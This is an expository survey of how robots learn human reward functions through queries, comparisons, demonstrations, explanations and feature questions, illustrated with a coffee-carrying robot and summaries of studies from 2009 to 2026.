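An experiment from September 2026 suggests that information gain can become a worse criterion for choosing queries as the number of features grows. Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, simulated people using assistive devices such as exoskeletons. Each user tries a new setting and compares it with the previous one. The reward depends on outcomes for the user, such as energy use, and the learner has to learn both the reward and what outcomes each setting produces.

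With eight outcomes, the learner needed 958 randomly chosen questions to reduce its error in predicting preferences to 10%, compared with 563 questions chosen by mutual information (another name for information gain). This advantage disappeared as the number of outcomes grew, and at the highest number tested, choosing by mutual information took more questions than choosing randomly.

Park and Collins suggest that choosing questions by mutual information favors those that address disagreements in regions where the learner has little data. Their reward model is a flexible curve, so the candidate curves can fit all the answers so far and still extrapolate very differently. With more dimensions there are more such regions, and settling a disagreement in one may reveal little about the rest.

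Their alternative, Boundary Lookahead, scores a setting by what it would teach the learner about other comparisons. The learner first picks 32 target settings whose comparison with the current one looks informative and whose outcomes it could predict better with more data. For each setting it might try, it then calculates

score = average information gain of the target comparisons now − their expected average after trying the setting

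A high score means that trying the setting would leave less to learn from the targets. With eight outcomes, this rule needed 413 questions, and it kept its advantage over random choice as the number of outcomes grew. At two minutes per question, a real user would need nearly 14 hours to answer them all. About 50 questions were enough when the test left out pairs that were close in reward.

The result doesn't show that information gain fails for sparse rewards, because the simulated rewards were not sparse and a longer list meant more outcomes that mattered. The number of device settings also grew with the number of outcomes, and the mutual-information rule used its best prediction of each outcome without allowing for error. A robot that can compute the features of every route exactly doesn't have such prediction errors. When a run had not reached 10% error after 1,000 questions, Park and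 Collins extrapolated its learning curve, which probably affected the highest-dimensional results most.

Unlike theirs, the eight-feature robot considers only eight possible rewards, and every question that separates them is useful. If a learner has a thousand features and a prior that allows all of them to matter, its candidate rewards can disagree in far more ways that are irrelevant to any person's preferences. Assuming sparsity therefore both reduces the number of answers needed to fit the weights and keeps the choice of questions focused on plausible rewards.

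Park and Collins also tested what happened when the learner's list of outcomes was wrong. The learner's error rose modestly when the list included outcomes that didn't affect the reward, and sharply when it left out outcomes that did. They recommend keeping any feature that is moderately likely to matter, but not adding measurements indiscriminately.

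## Correcting the prior when earlier teaching left some features undecided

A robot that assumes a sparse reward still has to find out which few features matter, and earlier teaching can help. If someone has shown the coffee robot ten ways to carry the cup, those demonstrations contain evidence about the laptop, the person and everything else on the desk. But they can also leave the robot with firm beliefs about features the teacher was not thinking about. In two papers from 2026, Merker and colleagues use the demonstrations to decide which beliefs the robot should keep and which it should ask about.

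### What variation across demonstrations reveals

A common way to interpret demonstrations is to look for what stays the same across them. *Shades of Success* (Genua, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) uses this to grade how well robots handle objects. From 30 successful demonstrations of a task, the method measures how much the objects' relative positions vary at each stage, and counts a direction as a requirement of the task if it varies by less than a fixed threshold. A peg has to line up with its hole, but a cube can face any way when the robot sets it down, so the grade ignores the cube's orientation. On seven simulated tasks, the method recovered the requirements with 94% accuracy.

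Those demonstrations came from scripted programs, which don't get distracted. There is some support for interpreting human demonstrations the same way. *Analytical-stochastic model of motor difficulty for three-dimensional manipulation tasks* cites Todorov and colleagues' observation that people let variability build up in the dimensions that don't affect a task. But people also let a feature vary when they are too busy to attend to it, as the teacher did while concentrating on keeping the cup upright.

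In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, published in May 2026, Merker and colleagues therefore use variation to answer a narrower question, which is whether the teacher reliably controlled a feature. The robot computes each feature's variance across the demonstrations. A raw variance is hard to interpret, because some features have more room to vary than others, so the robot needs to know what to expect. Merker and colleagues simulate teachers who attend to every possible combination of features. For each feature, they collect the variances from sets of ten demonstrations, separately for teachers who attended to it and teachers who did not, and fit a chi-squared distribution to each collection. The robot then compares every possible set S of neglected features:

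P(S | variances) ∝ P(S) × product over features of P(variance | neglected or attended)

It adopts the most probable set. Suppose that in the simulations the coffee robot's distance from the laptop had a typical variance of 0.1 when the teacher attended to it and 1 when they did not. If the variance across ten real demonstrations is 0.2, the teacher is about ten times as likely to have attended to the distance as to have ignored it. If the variance is 0.3, the teacher is six times as likely to have ignored it. A small change in variance can therefore reverse the conclusion, which also depends on how closely the simulated teachers resemble real ones.

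Features that nobody cares about also vary widely. To avoid asking about them, the robot first uses a language model to predict from a task description which features a typical person would consider necessary. This also keeps the number of possible feature sets manageable. Going from eight features to four, for example, reduces it from 256 to 16.

The product in the formula treats the variances as independent, so the test can miss a neglected feature. If the person sits right beside the laptop, a teacher who controls only the distance from the laptop also keeps the distance from the person steady, and the robot will conclude that the teacher attended to both. The test also provides little evidence about a feature that hardly varies under any teacher, for instance because an obstacle stands at the edge of the workspace.

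The May paper's remedy was to name the neglected feature and ask for more demonstrations. Twelve people taught a real robot arm with no guidance, after watching the robot's current attempt, and after being told the neglected feature. The learned reward improved on average only when the feature was named and the learner assumed that people had attended mainly to it. When the learner weighted all features equally, the same demonstrations made the reward slightly worse.

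### How false confidence uses up questions

*Asking Smarter Questions*, from October 2026, replaces the extra demonstrations with comparisons. Bıyık and colleagues introduced the usual way to combine demonstrations and comparisons, which is to turn the demonstrations into a prior and then choose comparisons by information gain. They prove that this order yields at least as much information as starting with comparisons. However, the proof measures information under the robot's own model of the teacher. That model uses a single rationality coefficient, a number for how reliably the teacher optimises the reward, for every feature.

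If the robot uses one coefficient for every feature, it wrongly infers that a teacher who neglects a feature doesn't care about it, and each further careless demonstration makes it more certain that the feature's weight is 0.

Suppose the true weight is 2, so the person picks the route that is one unit farther from them 88% of the time. In the bell-curve approximation, a robot that starts with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 for this weight needs about 7 such answers before its best estimate reaches 1, half the true value. If careless teaching has shrunk the variance to 0.1, it needs about 67. The robot is also unlikely to ask those questions if it chooses them by information gain, because the low variance makes it confident about this weight already.

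Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of the problem in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. The higher the rationality coefficient a robot assumes, the more confident it becomes after each piece of feedback. If the person makes a mistake, the probability of that feedback under their true reward falls exponentially as the assumed coefficient rises. If the person makes no mistakes, the true reward remains among the best explanations even when the assumed coefficient is too low. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise guessing low when the right value is unknown.

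Lowering a single coefficient shared by all features would protect the coffee robot from its false belief about the person, but it would also discard good evidence about the laptop, so the robot has to lower its confidence feature by feature.

### A prior in three blocks

*Asking Smarter Questions* starts from the diagnosis, which sorts the features into well taught, underspecified and irrelevant. Merker and colleagues sample weights from the ordinary posterior and fit a multivariate Gaussian to them, with mean μ and covariance Σ. They then adjust the Gaussian separately for each group of features.

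For the well-taught features, the robot keeps the fitted mean and covariance. For the underspecified features, it sets the mean to zero and the precision to zero, which makes every value of those weights equally plausible. Their cap on the length of w stops this flat belief from spreading without limit. For the irrelevant features, it sets the mean to zero and chooses a high precision, so that the weights stay near zero unless the answers push hard against them. With the groups in that order, the new precision matrix is

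Λ = [(Σᵒᵒ)⁻¹, 0, 0; 0, 0, 0; 0, 0, diag(λ)]

Here Σᵒᵒ is the part of the covariance matrix that covers the well-taught features. Merker and colleagues invert this part alone instead of copying the matching part of the full inverse, which would give each weight's precision treating all the other weights as known, including those the robot is about to forget. The zeros off the diagonal remove every link between the groups, so a false belief about the person can't later shift the estimate of the laptop's weight.

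Each irrelevant feature has its own λ:

λ = c × (median precision of the well-taught weights)

To find c, the robot asks a language model ten times whether the feature is relevant. The value of c is the share of replies that the feature is irrelevant, and the feature goes into the irrelevant group if c is more than half.

Suppose the coffee robot's demonstrations covered the laptop well, neglected the person and said nothing meaningful about an apple. The ordinary posterior gives the three weights means of 1, 0 and 0.3, each with a variance of 0.1 and so a precision of 10. If nine of ten replies call the apple irrelevant, the apple's λ is 9. Leaving aside the cap on length, the corrected prior has means of 1, 0 and 0 and the precision matrix

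Λ = [10, 0, 0; 0, 0, 0; 0, 0, 9]

The table shows what the robot expects to learn from a pair that differs by one unit in a single feature. A variance of 1 stands in for the flat belief about the person's weight.

| Feature that differs | Information gain under the ordinary posterior (bits) | Information gain under the corrected prior (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the laptop | 0.014 | 0.014 |
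| Distance from the person | 0.017 | 0.135 |
| Distance from the apple | 0.017 | 0.019 |

Under the ordinary posterior, the robot has almost no reason to prefer one question to another. Under the corrected prior, a question about the person is about seven times as informative as one about the apple, and nearly ten times as informative as one about the laptop. Information gain depends on the variance of the reward difference between the two options. The corrected prior makes nearly all of that variance come from the underspecified feature, so the same selection rule now picks pairs that differ in that feature.

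### Telling the person what to look at

Two routes that differ in their distance from the person usually differ in other ways too, and the person may choose based on one of those other differences. *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features* (Bower and Balzano, 2020) proposes that people often compare two items only on the features that stand out, such as the few on which the items differ most. It cites a study in which people judged how compact legislative districts were. People chose district A over B every time and B over C 67% of the time, but A over C only 70% of the time. If each district had a single score, people should choose A over C at least as reliably as they choose A over B. The paper suggests that A's jagged or smooth outline decided some comparisons, while B and C looked so alike that people had to consider all the features.

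Merker and colleagues put attention into the Bradley–Terry model with a vector β, which has one entry per feature and can change from question to question:

P(A preferred | w, β) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σₗ βₗ wₗ Δφₗ))

If βₗ is zero, the user answers as though feature l did not exist. Without guidance, the robot assumes the same positive value, β₀, for every feature. The robot can also explain its question, for example by telling the user that it is uncertain about the distance to the person and asking them to focus on that. In that case, it sets βₗ to β₀ for the underspecified features and to zero for the rest.

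This changes which questions are informative. The earlier trade-off, one unit farther from the person and one unit nearer to the laptop, provided 0.16 bits. If the person follows the explanation, the laptop drops out of the formula and no longer helps to balance the options, so the same pair provides 0.13 bits, exactly as much as a pair that differs only in distance from the person.

The assumption is risky if the person doesn't follow the explanation. Suppose their weight on distance from themselves is 0.5 and their weight on distance from the laptop is 1. If they consider both, the reward difference is −0.5 and they pick A only 38% of the time. After many such answers, a robot that assumes they ignored the laptop will conclude that their weight on distance from themselves is −0.5, as if they wanted the coffee closer. Pairs in which both options are equally far from the laptop would avoid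 this error, but the robot's formula doesn't favor them because it assumes that the laptop difference has no effect on the answer.

How well people follow such requests is partly an open question. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught people the scoring rules of a simple delivery game and asked them to compare pairs of routes. When the question asked which route had "better immediate outcomes" rather than which they preferred, answers moved slightly towards the points scored along the route, as intended. Training people to calculate the score moved their answers further. In a version of the game with random events, one rewording significantly shifted answers towards a rule the researchers weren't aiming for. The researchers were steering how people judge a whole route rather than which feature they look at, and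 each wording had only nine or ten participants. Still, the results suggest that we shouldn't assume a one-sentence instruction fully controls what people attend to.

### Simulated and real users

Merker and colleagues tested the corrected prior in two simulated scenes. In the coffee task, the reward depended on the cup's distance from the laptop and the person, its height above the table and its tilt. In the other scene, an arm carried a sharp utensil past a stove and a person and under a rack, and the reward also depended on how directly the utensil pointed at the person. Each scene had four irrelevant objects. A simulated teacher gave ten demonstrations while ignoring one or two of the four relevant features. The researchers tested all ten such combinations in each scene, for 20 configurations in total, and ran each with five random seeds.

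They scored each learned reward by the true reward of the 20 test trajectories it ranked highest. On average across all 20 configurations, the corrected prior beat the ordinary posterior by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gap was 30.8%, after four questions in the stove scene, when the teacher had ignored both the distance from the person and the direction of the utensil.

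In tests of partial versions of the method, fitting a bell curve without editing it did slightly worse than the ordinary posterior, so the edits produce the gain and also make up for this small loss. Pulling only the irrelevant weights towards zero helped, but less than the full correction. The full correction also beat a robot that kept the ordinary posterior and chose questions to learn about the underspecified features. Choosing questions well is therefore not enough if the robot still uses a false belief to interpret the answers.

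The correction also matters less when almost any question exposes the neglected feature. In a kitchen test, the robot learned in simulation how to carry a knife past a stove and a cat, and a real arm then performed the highest-ranked motions. When the teacher had neglected the distance from the cat or the stove, the robot using the ordinary posterior still moved the knife too close to it after ten questions, while the robot using the corrected prior kept the knife clear. When the teacher had neglected where the knife pointed, even random questions worked about as well, because the knife's direction varied so much across the available motions that nearly every pair was informative about it.

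In the user study, 12 participants compared simulated coffee routes. Each participant worked with both the ordinary and the corrected prior, with and without an explanation. In each of these four conditions, they answered ten questions after the simulated teacher had neglected the laptop and ten after it had neglected the person. The corrected prior and the explanation each improved the learned reward (both p < 0.001). They helped about equally when used alone, and together they improved the reward by more than the sum of their separate effects (p = 0.002).

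Explanations also made the questions easier to answer, made their purpose clearer, and lowered participants' workload ratings from about 25 to about 17 out of 100. The prior had no effect on workload. Participants did not clearly prefer any of the four conditions, and some disliked the narrow focus. One was unsure how much to prioritize the named feature over the others, and another liked balancing the features.

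These are strong effects for such a small group, but the study tested the method in favourable conditions. The robot had the correct list of well-taught, underspecified and irrelevant features, so participants never saw the result of a wrong diagnosis. The researchers also told participants what made a route good, including that it should stay away from both the laptop and the person. The study therefore shows that people can convey a known goal better with this help, but not how well the help works when they have to figure out their own preferences.

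Merker and colleagues also compared these workload ratings with those from the 12 people in the May study, who had guided a real arm by hand. Physical demand was 4 out of 100 for comparisons and 32 for guiding the arm. Overall workload was lower for comparisons, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### When explanations stop helping

In the simulations, explanations helped at first but later hurt. When the teacher had neglected one feature, the quality of the reward learned with explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined. When the robot kept the ordinary posterior, its performance levelled off lower with explanations than without them.

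This happens because a person who attends only to their own distance gives answers from which the robot can learn how much that distance matters, but not how it compares with the laptop. Since the length of w is capped, increasing the weight for the person forces the laptop's weight down whatever the demonstrations showed, so the robot may get the balance between them wrong. Bower and Balzano prove that comparisons can identify all the weights only if the differences people attend to cover every feature direction, which is impossible when their explanations always name the same feature.

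This seems to conflict with the user study, where explanations still helped after ten questions with one neglected feature. The likely reason is that simulated users weigh all eight features perfectly without an explanation, so an explanation can only remove information from their answers, whereas real people can't do that and an explanation gives them a task they can manage. The simulations therefore probably understate the early benefit of explanations, but the missing trade-offs would eventually be a problem with real people too.

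Merker and colleagues suggest widening the explanation as the robot resolves the underspecified features, so that later questions include the well-taught ones again. The coffee robot could ask first about the person alone, then about the person weighed against the laptop. Nobody has tested when to switch or whether changing the instructions would confuse people.

### When the diagnosis is wrong

The method takes the three groups as given, so any mistake in them affects its results. In some simulations, a well-taught feature was wrongly marked as underspecified, such as height above the table in the coffee scene. The robot then resets a correct weight to zero and starts out worse than it would have with the right groups. This mistake does fairly little harm, because the belief is flat and the robot will ask about the feature and relearn it.

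Marking a relevant feature as irrelevant is a more serious error. In the coffee example, the apple's weight has a precision of 9. If the person did care about the apple, with a weight of 2, the robot would need about 60 answers about it for its estimate to reach 1, and under the corrected prior it would have little reason to ask for any of them. Less agreement among the replies would help only a little. If the apple had been called irrelevant in only six of the ten replies, the precision would still be 6 and the robot would need about 40 answers. With explanations, the robot would learn nothing about the apple, because β would be zero.

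The prompt makes this mistake more likely for people with unusual preferences. It instructs the language model to judge what a typical person would consider necessary, and to label a feature irrelevant if its importance is unclear. This is a sensible way to avoid pointless questions about forks and markers, but the robot learns from a person's answers to find out how their preferences differ from the typical person's.

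Related work from the same laboratory suggests that the robot should treat such labels as advice. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to read an instruction, such as to stay away from the laptop, and mark which parts of the scene mattered. One learner deleted everything else from its input. Another kept the full input but was penalized whenever a part marked irrelevant changed its reward. Both did well with perfect labels. With the language model's labels, the first learner did poorly, especially as the number of demonstrations grew, while the second stayed reliable. The corrected prior resembles the penalty, since enough answers can overcome it, but the zeros in β resemble deletion.

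A robot could also revise the groups as answers arrive, which Merker and colleagues leave to future work. If the person keeps choosing routes the robot expected them to reject, and those routes all pass far from the apple, the robot has reason to move the apple out of the irrelevant group. The May paper suggests a more direct check before collecting more teaching, in which the robot names the features it is unsure about and asks whether they matter.

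## Asking about the features as well as the options

If a robot is unsure whether the person cares about the apple, it can ask, instead of showing pairs of routes and inferring the answer from the person's choices. A direct question can be much more informative than a comparison, but it relies on people knowing why they prefer one route and being able to say so. It also takes effort they could have spent on another comparison.

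### When a word has no agreed definition

Direct questions are hardest to avoid when people think in terms that the learner can't compute. In their 2010 paper, Boutilier and colleagues consider a buyer who wants a "safe" car. A parent may mean air bags and child restraints, while someone who likes fast cars may mean the brakes and roll bars. The catalogue lists all of these parts but has no entry for safety, and no single entry would suit both buyers. The paper models the reward of a car x as

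u(x) = r(x) + b · c(x)

Here r(x) is the usual weighted sum of catalogue features. The term c(x) is 1 if the car meets the buyer's own definition of "safe" and 0 otherwise, and b is the bonus the buyer attaches to safety. The weights, the bonus and the definition are initially unknown to the learner. It assumes only that the definition is a list of features a safe car must have or must lack.

The learner can ask for a comparison, or it can ask a membership query, such as whether the buyer considers a particular car safe. If the buyer prefers x to y, what the learner can conclude depends on which of the two cars is safe:

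r(x) − r(y) > 0, if both are safe

r(x) + b − r(y) > 0, if only x is safe

r(x) − r(y) − b > 0, if only y is safe

r(x) − r(y) > 0, if neither is safe

Suppose the coffee robot's user wants a safe route, and the robot knows that safety is worth 1.5 to them. Route x passes one unit farther from the person than route y and one unit nearer to the laptop. The laptop's weight is 1 and the person's weight, w, is somewhere between 0 and 2, so leaving safety aside, r(x) − r(y) = w − 1. The person picks x. If the routes are equally safe, w must be above 1. If only x is safe, w must be above −0.5, which the robot already knew. If only y is safe, w would have to be above 2.5, which is impossible, so the robot can discard every definition of "safe" under which y is safe and x is not.

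The same answer can therefore narrow the weights, narrow the definition or do neither. The robot has to store the four conditions together, because it can't update its belief about the weights without considering the definition. These conditions also treat every answer as correct, unlike the Bradley–Terry model.

### Letting regret choose the kind of question

A learner that settles the definition of "safe" before learning the weights could waste questions on details that don't affect the choice. But if it learns the weights first, it can't determine when it has enough information about them without some idea of what "safe" means.

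Boutilier and colleagues instead use minimax regret, the smallest worst-case loss the learner can guarantee, and take the worst case over definitions as well as weights. Let x be the option the learner would recommend now, and z the rival that beats it by most in the worst case. The loss has two parts:

reward regret = r(z) − r(x)

concept regret = b · [c(z) − c(x)]

If the reward regret is larger, the learner asks for a comparison between x and z. If the concept regret is larger, it asks whether one of them is safe.

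With the laptop at the back of the desk, the coffee robot might plan on the front route. In the worst case, the person's weight is 2 and only the back route is safe. The reward regret is then 1 and the concept regret is 1.5, so the robot asks whether the front route is safe. If the person says yes, the worst possible loss falls from 2.5 to 1. If they say no, the robot switches to the back route, and the worst possible loss also falls to 1. With only two routes, a direct comparison would settle the choice immediately. Membership queries are more useful when there are thousands of options and one fact about the definition affects many of them.

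The paper tested six strategies on simulated buyers. In the smaller problems, each product had 20 yes-or-no features, about 2,100 products were possible, and a definition of safety involved about three features. The strategy that chose between the two kinds of question by comparing the two regrets halved the minimax regret in about 12 queries. The actual loss fell faster, to about 2% of the initial regret after ten queries, and the learner found the best product after about 30 queries on average.

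Interleaving slightly outperformed the better of the two phased strategies, which gave priority to questions about the definition, but the difference was not significant. That phased strategy also used the current worst case to choose its membership queries, and it asked them only while concept regret remained. In larger problems, with about seven features per definition, strategies that tried to identify the whole definition did significantly worse than either of these. The order of the questions therefore seems to matter less than whether each one could change the decision.

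The more the person values a feature, the more precisely the learner must know its definition. *Online Feature Elicitation in Interactive Optimization* (Boutilier, Regan and Viappiani, 2009) studied the simpler case in which the weights are known. The learner needed about 5 membership queries to achieve the target reduction in regret when the bonus was 5% of the maximum reward, and about 25 when it was 50%. When the buyer gave one example of a safe product at the start, the initial regret fell by more than half. A robot that doesn't know what "safe" means could therefore begin by asking the person to show it one safe route.

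### Asking which feature decided the choice

Even when the learner can compute every feature, a choice between two routes doesn't reveal which feature was responsible for it. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, follow each comparison with a question about which feature mattered most. This reverses the explanations that Merker and colleagues use, in which the robot names the feature. Basu and colleagues assume that people tend to name the feature that contributes most to the reward difference:

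P(person names feature f | w) = exp(β |w_f Δφ_f|) / Σⱼ exp(β |wⱼ Δφⱼ|)

Here β measures how reliably the person identifies the reason. This is the version fitted to people's answers. The paper's main formula takes the absolute value of the feature difference but not of the weight, which implies that people would be least likely to name a feature they strongly dislike.

In the earlier example, the robot has eight candidate features, one with weight 2 and the rest with weight 0. A pair that sets four features against four yields 0.47 bits. If β is 1, asking for the reason as well raises the total to 1.02 bits, only a little more than the 0.95 bits from two well-chosen comparisons. But if β is 2, the reason alone yields 2.17 bits, more than any comparison could. When the robot doesn't know whether the weight is +2 or −2, its first comparison reveals nothing about which feature matters, but a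 reason yields 0.63 bits even when β is 1.

Basu and colleagues tested the idea on driving styles, with seven features such as speed and distance from other cars. In simulations, learning was faster when users also gave the reason for their choice, whether or not they made mistakes. When users were worse at naming reasons than the learner assumed, its performance fell towards that of learning from comparisons alone.

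In the user study, ten people answered 20 queries of each type. They then compared two trajectories in each of ten new situations, one optimised for each learned reward, and chose the trajectory from the reward learned with reasons 74% of the time. They also rated the feature questions as useful. However, both query types used the same number of pairs, and 20 comparisons with reasons can require 40 answers, so the study doesn't show that a reason is worth more than a second comparison.

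In a pilot study, people unexpectedly answered the comparisons more reliably when they also had to give a reason, with a fitted reliability of 5.65 instead of 1.6. For a reward difference of 1, that corresponds to choosing the better option more than 99% of the time instead of 83%. Giving a reason may make people think harder, but the two methods also chose different pairs. The pairs chosen for the combined question differed in very few features, which probably made them easier to compare.

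Letting people answer "I don't know" when asked for a reason also helped. In simulations with one true reward, the probability the learner assigned to weights close to the truth rose from about 0.6 to 0.8. It fell to 0.23 when the learner also predicted when people would skip the question. Basu and colleagues suspect that volume removal, which they used to choose the queries, works badly with this more realistic model of the user.

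### Setting a few weights at a time

Naming a feature shows that it matters but gives only rough evidence of how much. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), the person sets the weights of a few features while the learner fixes the others. The learner uses information gain to choose which features the person sets and what weights to give the rest.

In their example, Alice is designing a program that books flights. She would pay $5 extra to avoid a stopover and $3 extra to avoid flying overnight, but she forgets to mention overnight flights because the program has never wrongly chosen one. The learner sets the weight on stopovers to zero and offers her two versions of the remaining weights. One version would book a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. She picks the second, which reveals the preference she forgot to mention. The learner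 had to set the stopover weight wrong on purpose, because with the correct weight both versions might have booked the same nonstop flight.

The learner doesn't take the person's settings literally. It assumes that people choose settings because they like the resulting behaviour:

P(setting | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true reward of the resulting behaviour)

Suppose the coffee robot fixes the laptop's weight at 1 and gives the person a slider for the weight on their own distance. With the front, middle and back routes from the earlier regret example, settings below 0.67 produce the front route, settings from 0.67 to 1.5 produce the middle route, and higher settings produce the back route. Settings of 1.6 and 5 therefore count as the same answer. The slider offers a choice among three routes, which can give at most 1.6 bits of information, but it doesn't directly measure the weight the person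 puts on their distance.

Mindermann and colleagues tested 20 queries in a flight-booking task and a navigation task, each with 20 features. Freeing just one feature per query was effective if the learner chose that feature well. Optimising the fixed weights improved results further but required more computation. The method could also learn rewards that depended on interactions between features, even though each query used a simple weighted sum.

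These experiments used only simulated designers, so we don't know how much effort the method would take a real person. Adjusting one slider while watching the route change seems manageable, but adjusting three at once may not be. The method also can't learn the weight of a feature that never appears in the training environment. If none of Alice's example flights were overnight, the method couldn't learn that she dislikes overnight flights, whatever the other weights were set to.

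### Treating silence as evidence

When someone says they chose a mushroom for its colour and shape, a listener will probably assume that its weight didn't matter. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) builds this inference into reward learning. The learner asks which option the person prefers, which option is better on each feature, and which features mattered to the choice. It treats any feature the person doesn't mention as irrelevant.

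The learner uses the features the person mentions to create extra training data. It swaps the two options' values on the unmentioned features, assuming that the person would make the same choice. If the options differ in six features and the person mentions two, there are 15 ways to swap some or all of the other four, so one answer yields 16 training examples. Peng and colleagues use only values from the original pair because they cautiously assume that an unmentioned feature is irrelevant to this choice but may matter in others.

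In simulations, the full method learned faster than a method that used comparisons alone, and the advantage was largest when only one of the six mushroom features mattered. It also did better on a flight-booking task with eight features, where a language model inferred the relevant features from people's written descriptions.

Even so, an unmentioned feature may still matter. Suppose the person's true weights are 2 for their own distance and 1 for the laptop. They choose a route one unit farther from themselves and one unit nearer to the laptop, and mention only their own distance. The robot adds a second pair with the laptop difference reversed and assumes the person would again choose the route farther from themselves. That assumption is correct, but the two pairs together fit best when the laptop's weight is zero, so the robot concludes that the laptop doesn't matter when it only matters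 less than the person's own distance.

Researchers who study people's choices have a similar problem. Arora, Quaife and colleagues (2022), in *Discrete choice analysis of health worker job preferences in Ethiopia*, note that standard models often can't distinguish people who ignored an attribute from people who gave it little value, and so overestimate how many ignored it. A learner that tracks its uncertainty will also become far too confident about the features the person did mention if it counts 16 versions of one answer as independent evidence.

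Peng and colleagues also compared the burden of the three kinds of question in a study with 36 people, 12 for each kind, who each answered 30 queries. People who compared both the mushrooms and their individual features took longer, felt more frustrated and found it harder to describe their preferences than people who only compared mushrooms. People who made both comparisons and also described the important features showed no significant increase in time or frustration.

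Adding a task is unlikely to reduce the burden, so differences between these small groups may explain the result. The researchers also gave participants the reward functions to work from, so the study tested whether people can report reasons they already know, which is easier than discovering their own.

### When a feature matters only sometimes

People may find it hard to say whether a feature matters, because the answer depends on the situation. Someone may want a full cup kept away from the laptop but not care where an empty one goes. A robot that learns one weight for distance from the laptop will be too careful with empty cups or too careless with full ones.

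In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) have the robot ask about one feature at a time. It shows the person two situations and asks which better respects that feature, such as distance from the laptop. The person can also answer that they are equal. The robot uses these answers to learn a calibrated feature, which adjusts the measured distance to reflect how much it matters in each situation. If the cup is empty, for example, every distance should receive about the same value. The robot then learns weights for the calibrated features from ordinary comparisons.

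Forsey-Smerek and colleagues tested this in three simulated kitchen tasks, in which the importance of a feature could depend on the heat of a stove, the weight of a block, the fullness of a cup or the sharpness of a utensil. The robot first asked 100 questions about one feature, or 300 questions divided among three features. It then learned new rewards that used the same features. With 5 to 10 comparisons for each new reward, it was up to 15% more accurate than the best alternative, and it reached the same accuracy with as little as a tenth of the comparisons.

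The alternatives also received 100 or 300 questions in advance, so the test was fair, but the method needs fewer questions only after that initial set. It makes sense for a household robot that will learn many tasks for the same person. For a single task, 100 questions about one feature could outnumber the later questions they make unnecessary.

Twelve people tried the method in sessions of 70 to 90 minutes. They answered 50 practice questions and then 100 about each of two features, distance from a person and distance from a stove. They felt that the calibrated features matched their preferences better than the original ones, with little further improvement after 50 questions. Six broadly agreed on how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person, while the others described five variations. A robot could start from the common pattern, but it would still have to ask about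 individual differences.

In the simulations, the robot also sometimes failed to learn that distance from the stove doesn't matter when the stove is off, because the situations were chosen at random and too few questions covered that case. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues suggest active selection as a possible remedy.

### Do people know their own reasons?

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people are largely unaware of what drives their choices and make up explanations afterwards. If they are right, a robot that asks for reasons may learn more about which explanations sound sensible than about the person's reward.

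Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found that people often know more than this. Participants made 100 choices between homes or films that varied in nine attributes, then reported how much weight they had given to each attribute. For the average participant, the correlation between reported weights and weights fitted to the choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for homes. Observers who saw all the same choices estimated the weights less accurately than the participants did, even though the observers earned a bonus for accuracy.

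About half the participants in the home studies had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the average correlations remained high when those participants were excluded. The researchers had told participants in advance to pay attention to how they chose, so people may do worse if they are asked without warning. Individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the traits the researchers measured reliably predicted who would do well.

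A study of how parents choose schools, *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, found much weaker agreement. The importance parents gave to an attribute and the weight fitted to their choices had an average correlation of about 0.4. Using the stated weights instead of the fitted ones would have changed 16% of the choices. Reasons are therefore useful evidence, but the robot should treat them as noisy and allow for differences between people.

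The simulations by Basu and colleagues suggest that random mistakes do limited harm. Consistent mistakes are more dangerous. Suppose the coffee robot's user doesn't care about their own distance but gives it as the reason every time because it sounds right. In the trade-off pair, with β at 1, each choice moves the robot's log odds on the weight of 2 up or down by 1. The choices alone lower the log odds by 0.46 on average, so the robot would eventually learn the truth. But each reason raises them by 1, so together the choices and reasons raise them by an average of 0.54 per query, and the robot becomes increasingly sure of the wrong weight. It could guard against this by checking whether a person's reasons help predict their later choices, and giving the reasons less influence if they don't.

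### Is the extra answer worth it?

Boutilier and colleagues also tested a combined query, which asks which of two products the buyer prefers and whether each one is safe. This resolves the ambiguity of the comparison but takes three answers. When it was counted as three queries, it did significantly worse than interleaving. They point out that answering three questions about the same two products may take much less effort than answering three separate queries, but they couldn't measure the difference because their buyers were simulated.

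To save the person effort, the learner can ask for a reason only when it needs one. In *Coactive Critiquing* (Teso, Dragone and Passerini, 2016), the learner recommends an option and the person improves it, which shows that the improved version is better. After each improvement, the learner checks whether any set of weights on its current features would rank all the pairs so far correctly. If none does, it asks why the person prefers the improved version and adds the stated reason as a new feature. A trip planner might learn this way that someone prefers indoor activities in winter.

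This rule saves effort when the existing features are adequate, but the learner may ask for a reason too late. The wrong weights may fit every answer for some time, as when the person always sits beside the laptop. The learner may also ask too often, because a single mistaken answer may make the record impossible to fit, and the learner could then ask for a reason every time. Teso and colleagues report that this did not happen in their simulations.

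### Features that people cannot name

People cannot always express the reason for a preference as a feature. Peng and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers a football to a basketball without caring about its size, colour or bounce. In other cases, people can name a property but cannot define it. *Let Me Clarify* (October 2026) calls these properties soft attributes. It helps people turn ideas such as the clarity of a text into something measurable, but leaves it to other methods to learn how much they value clarity.

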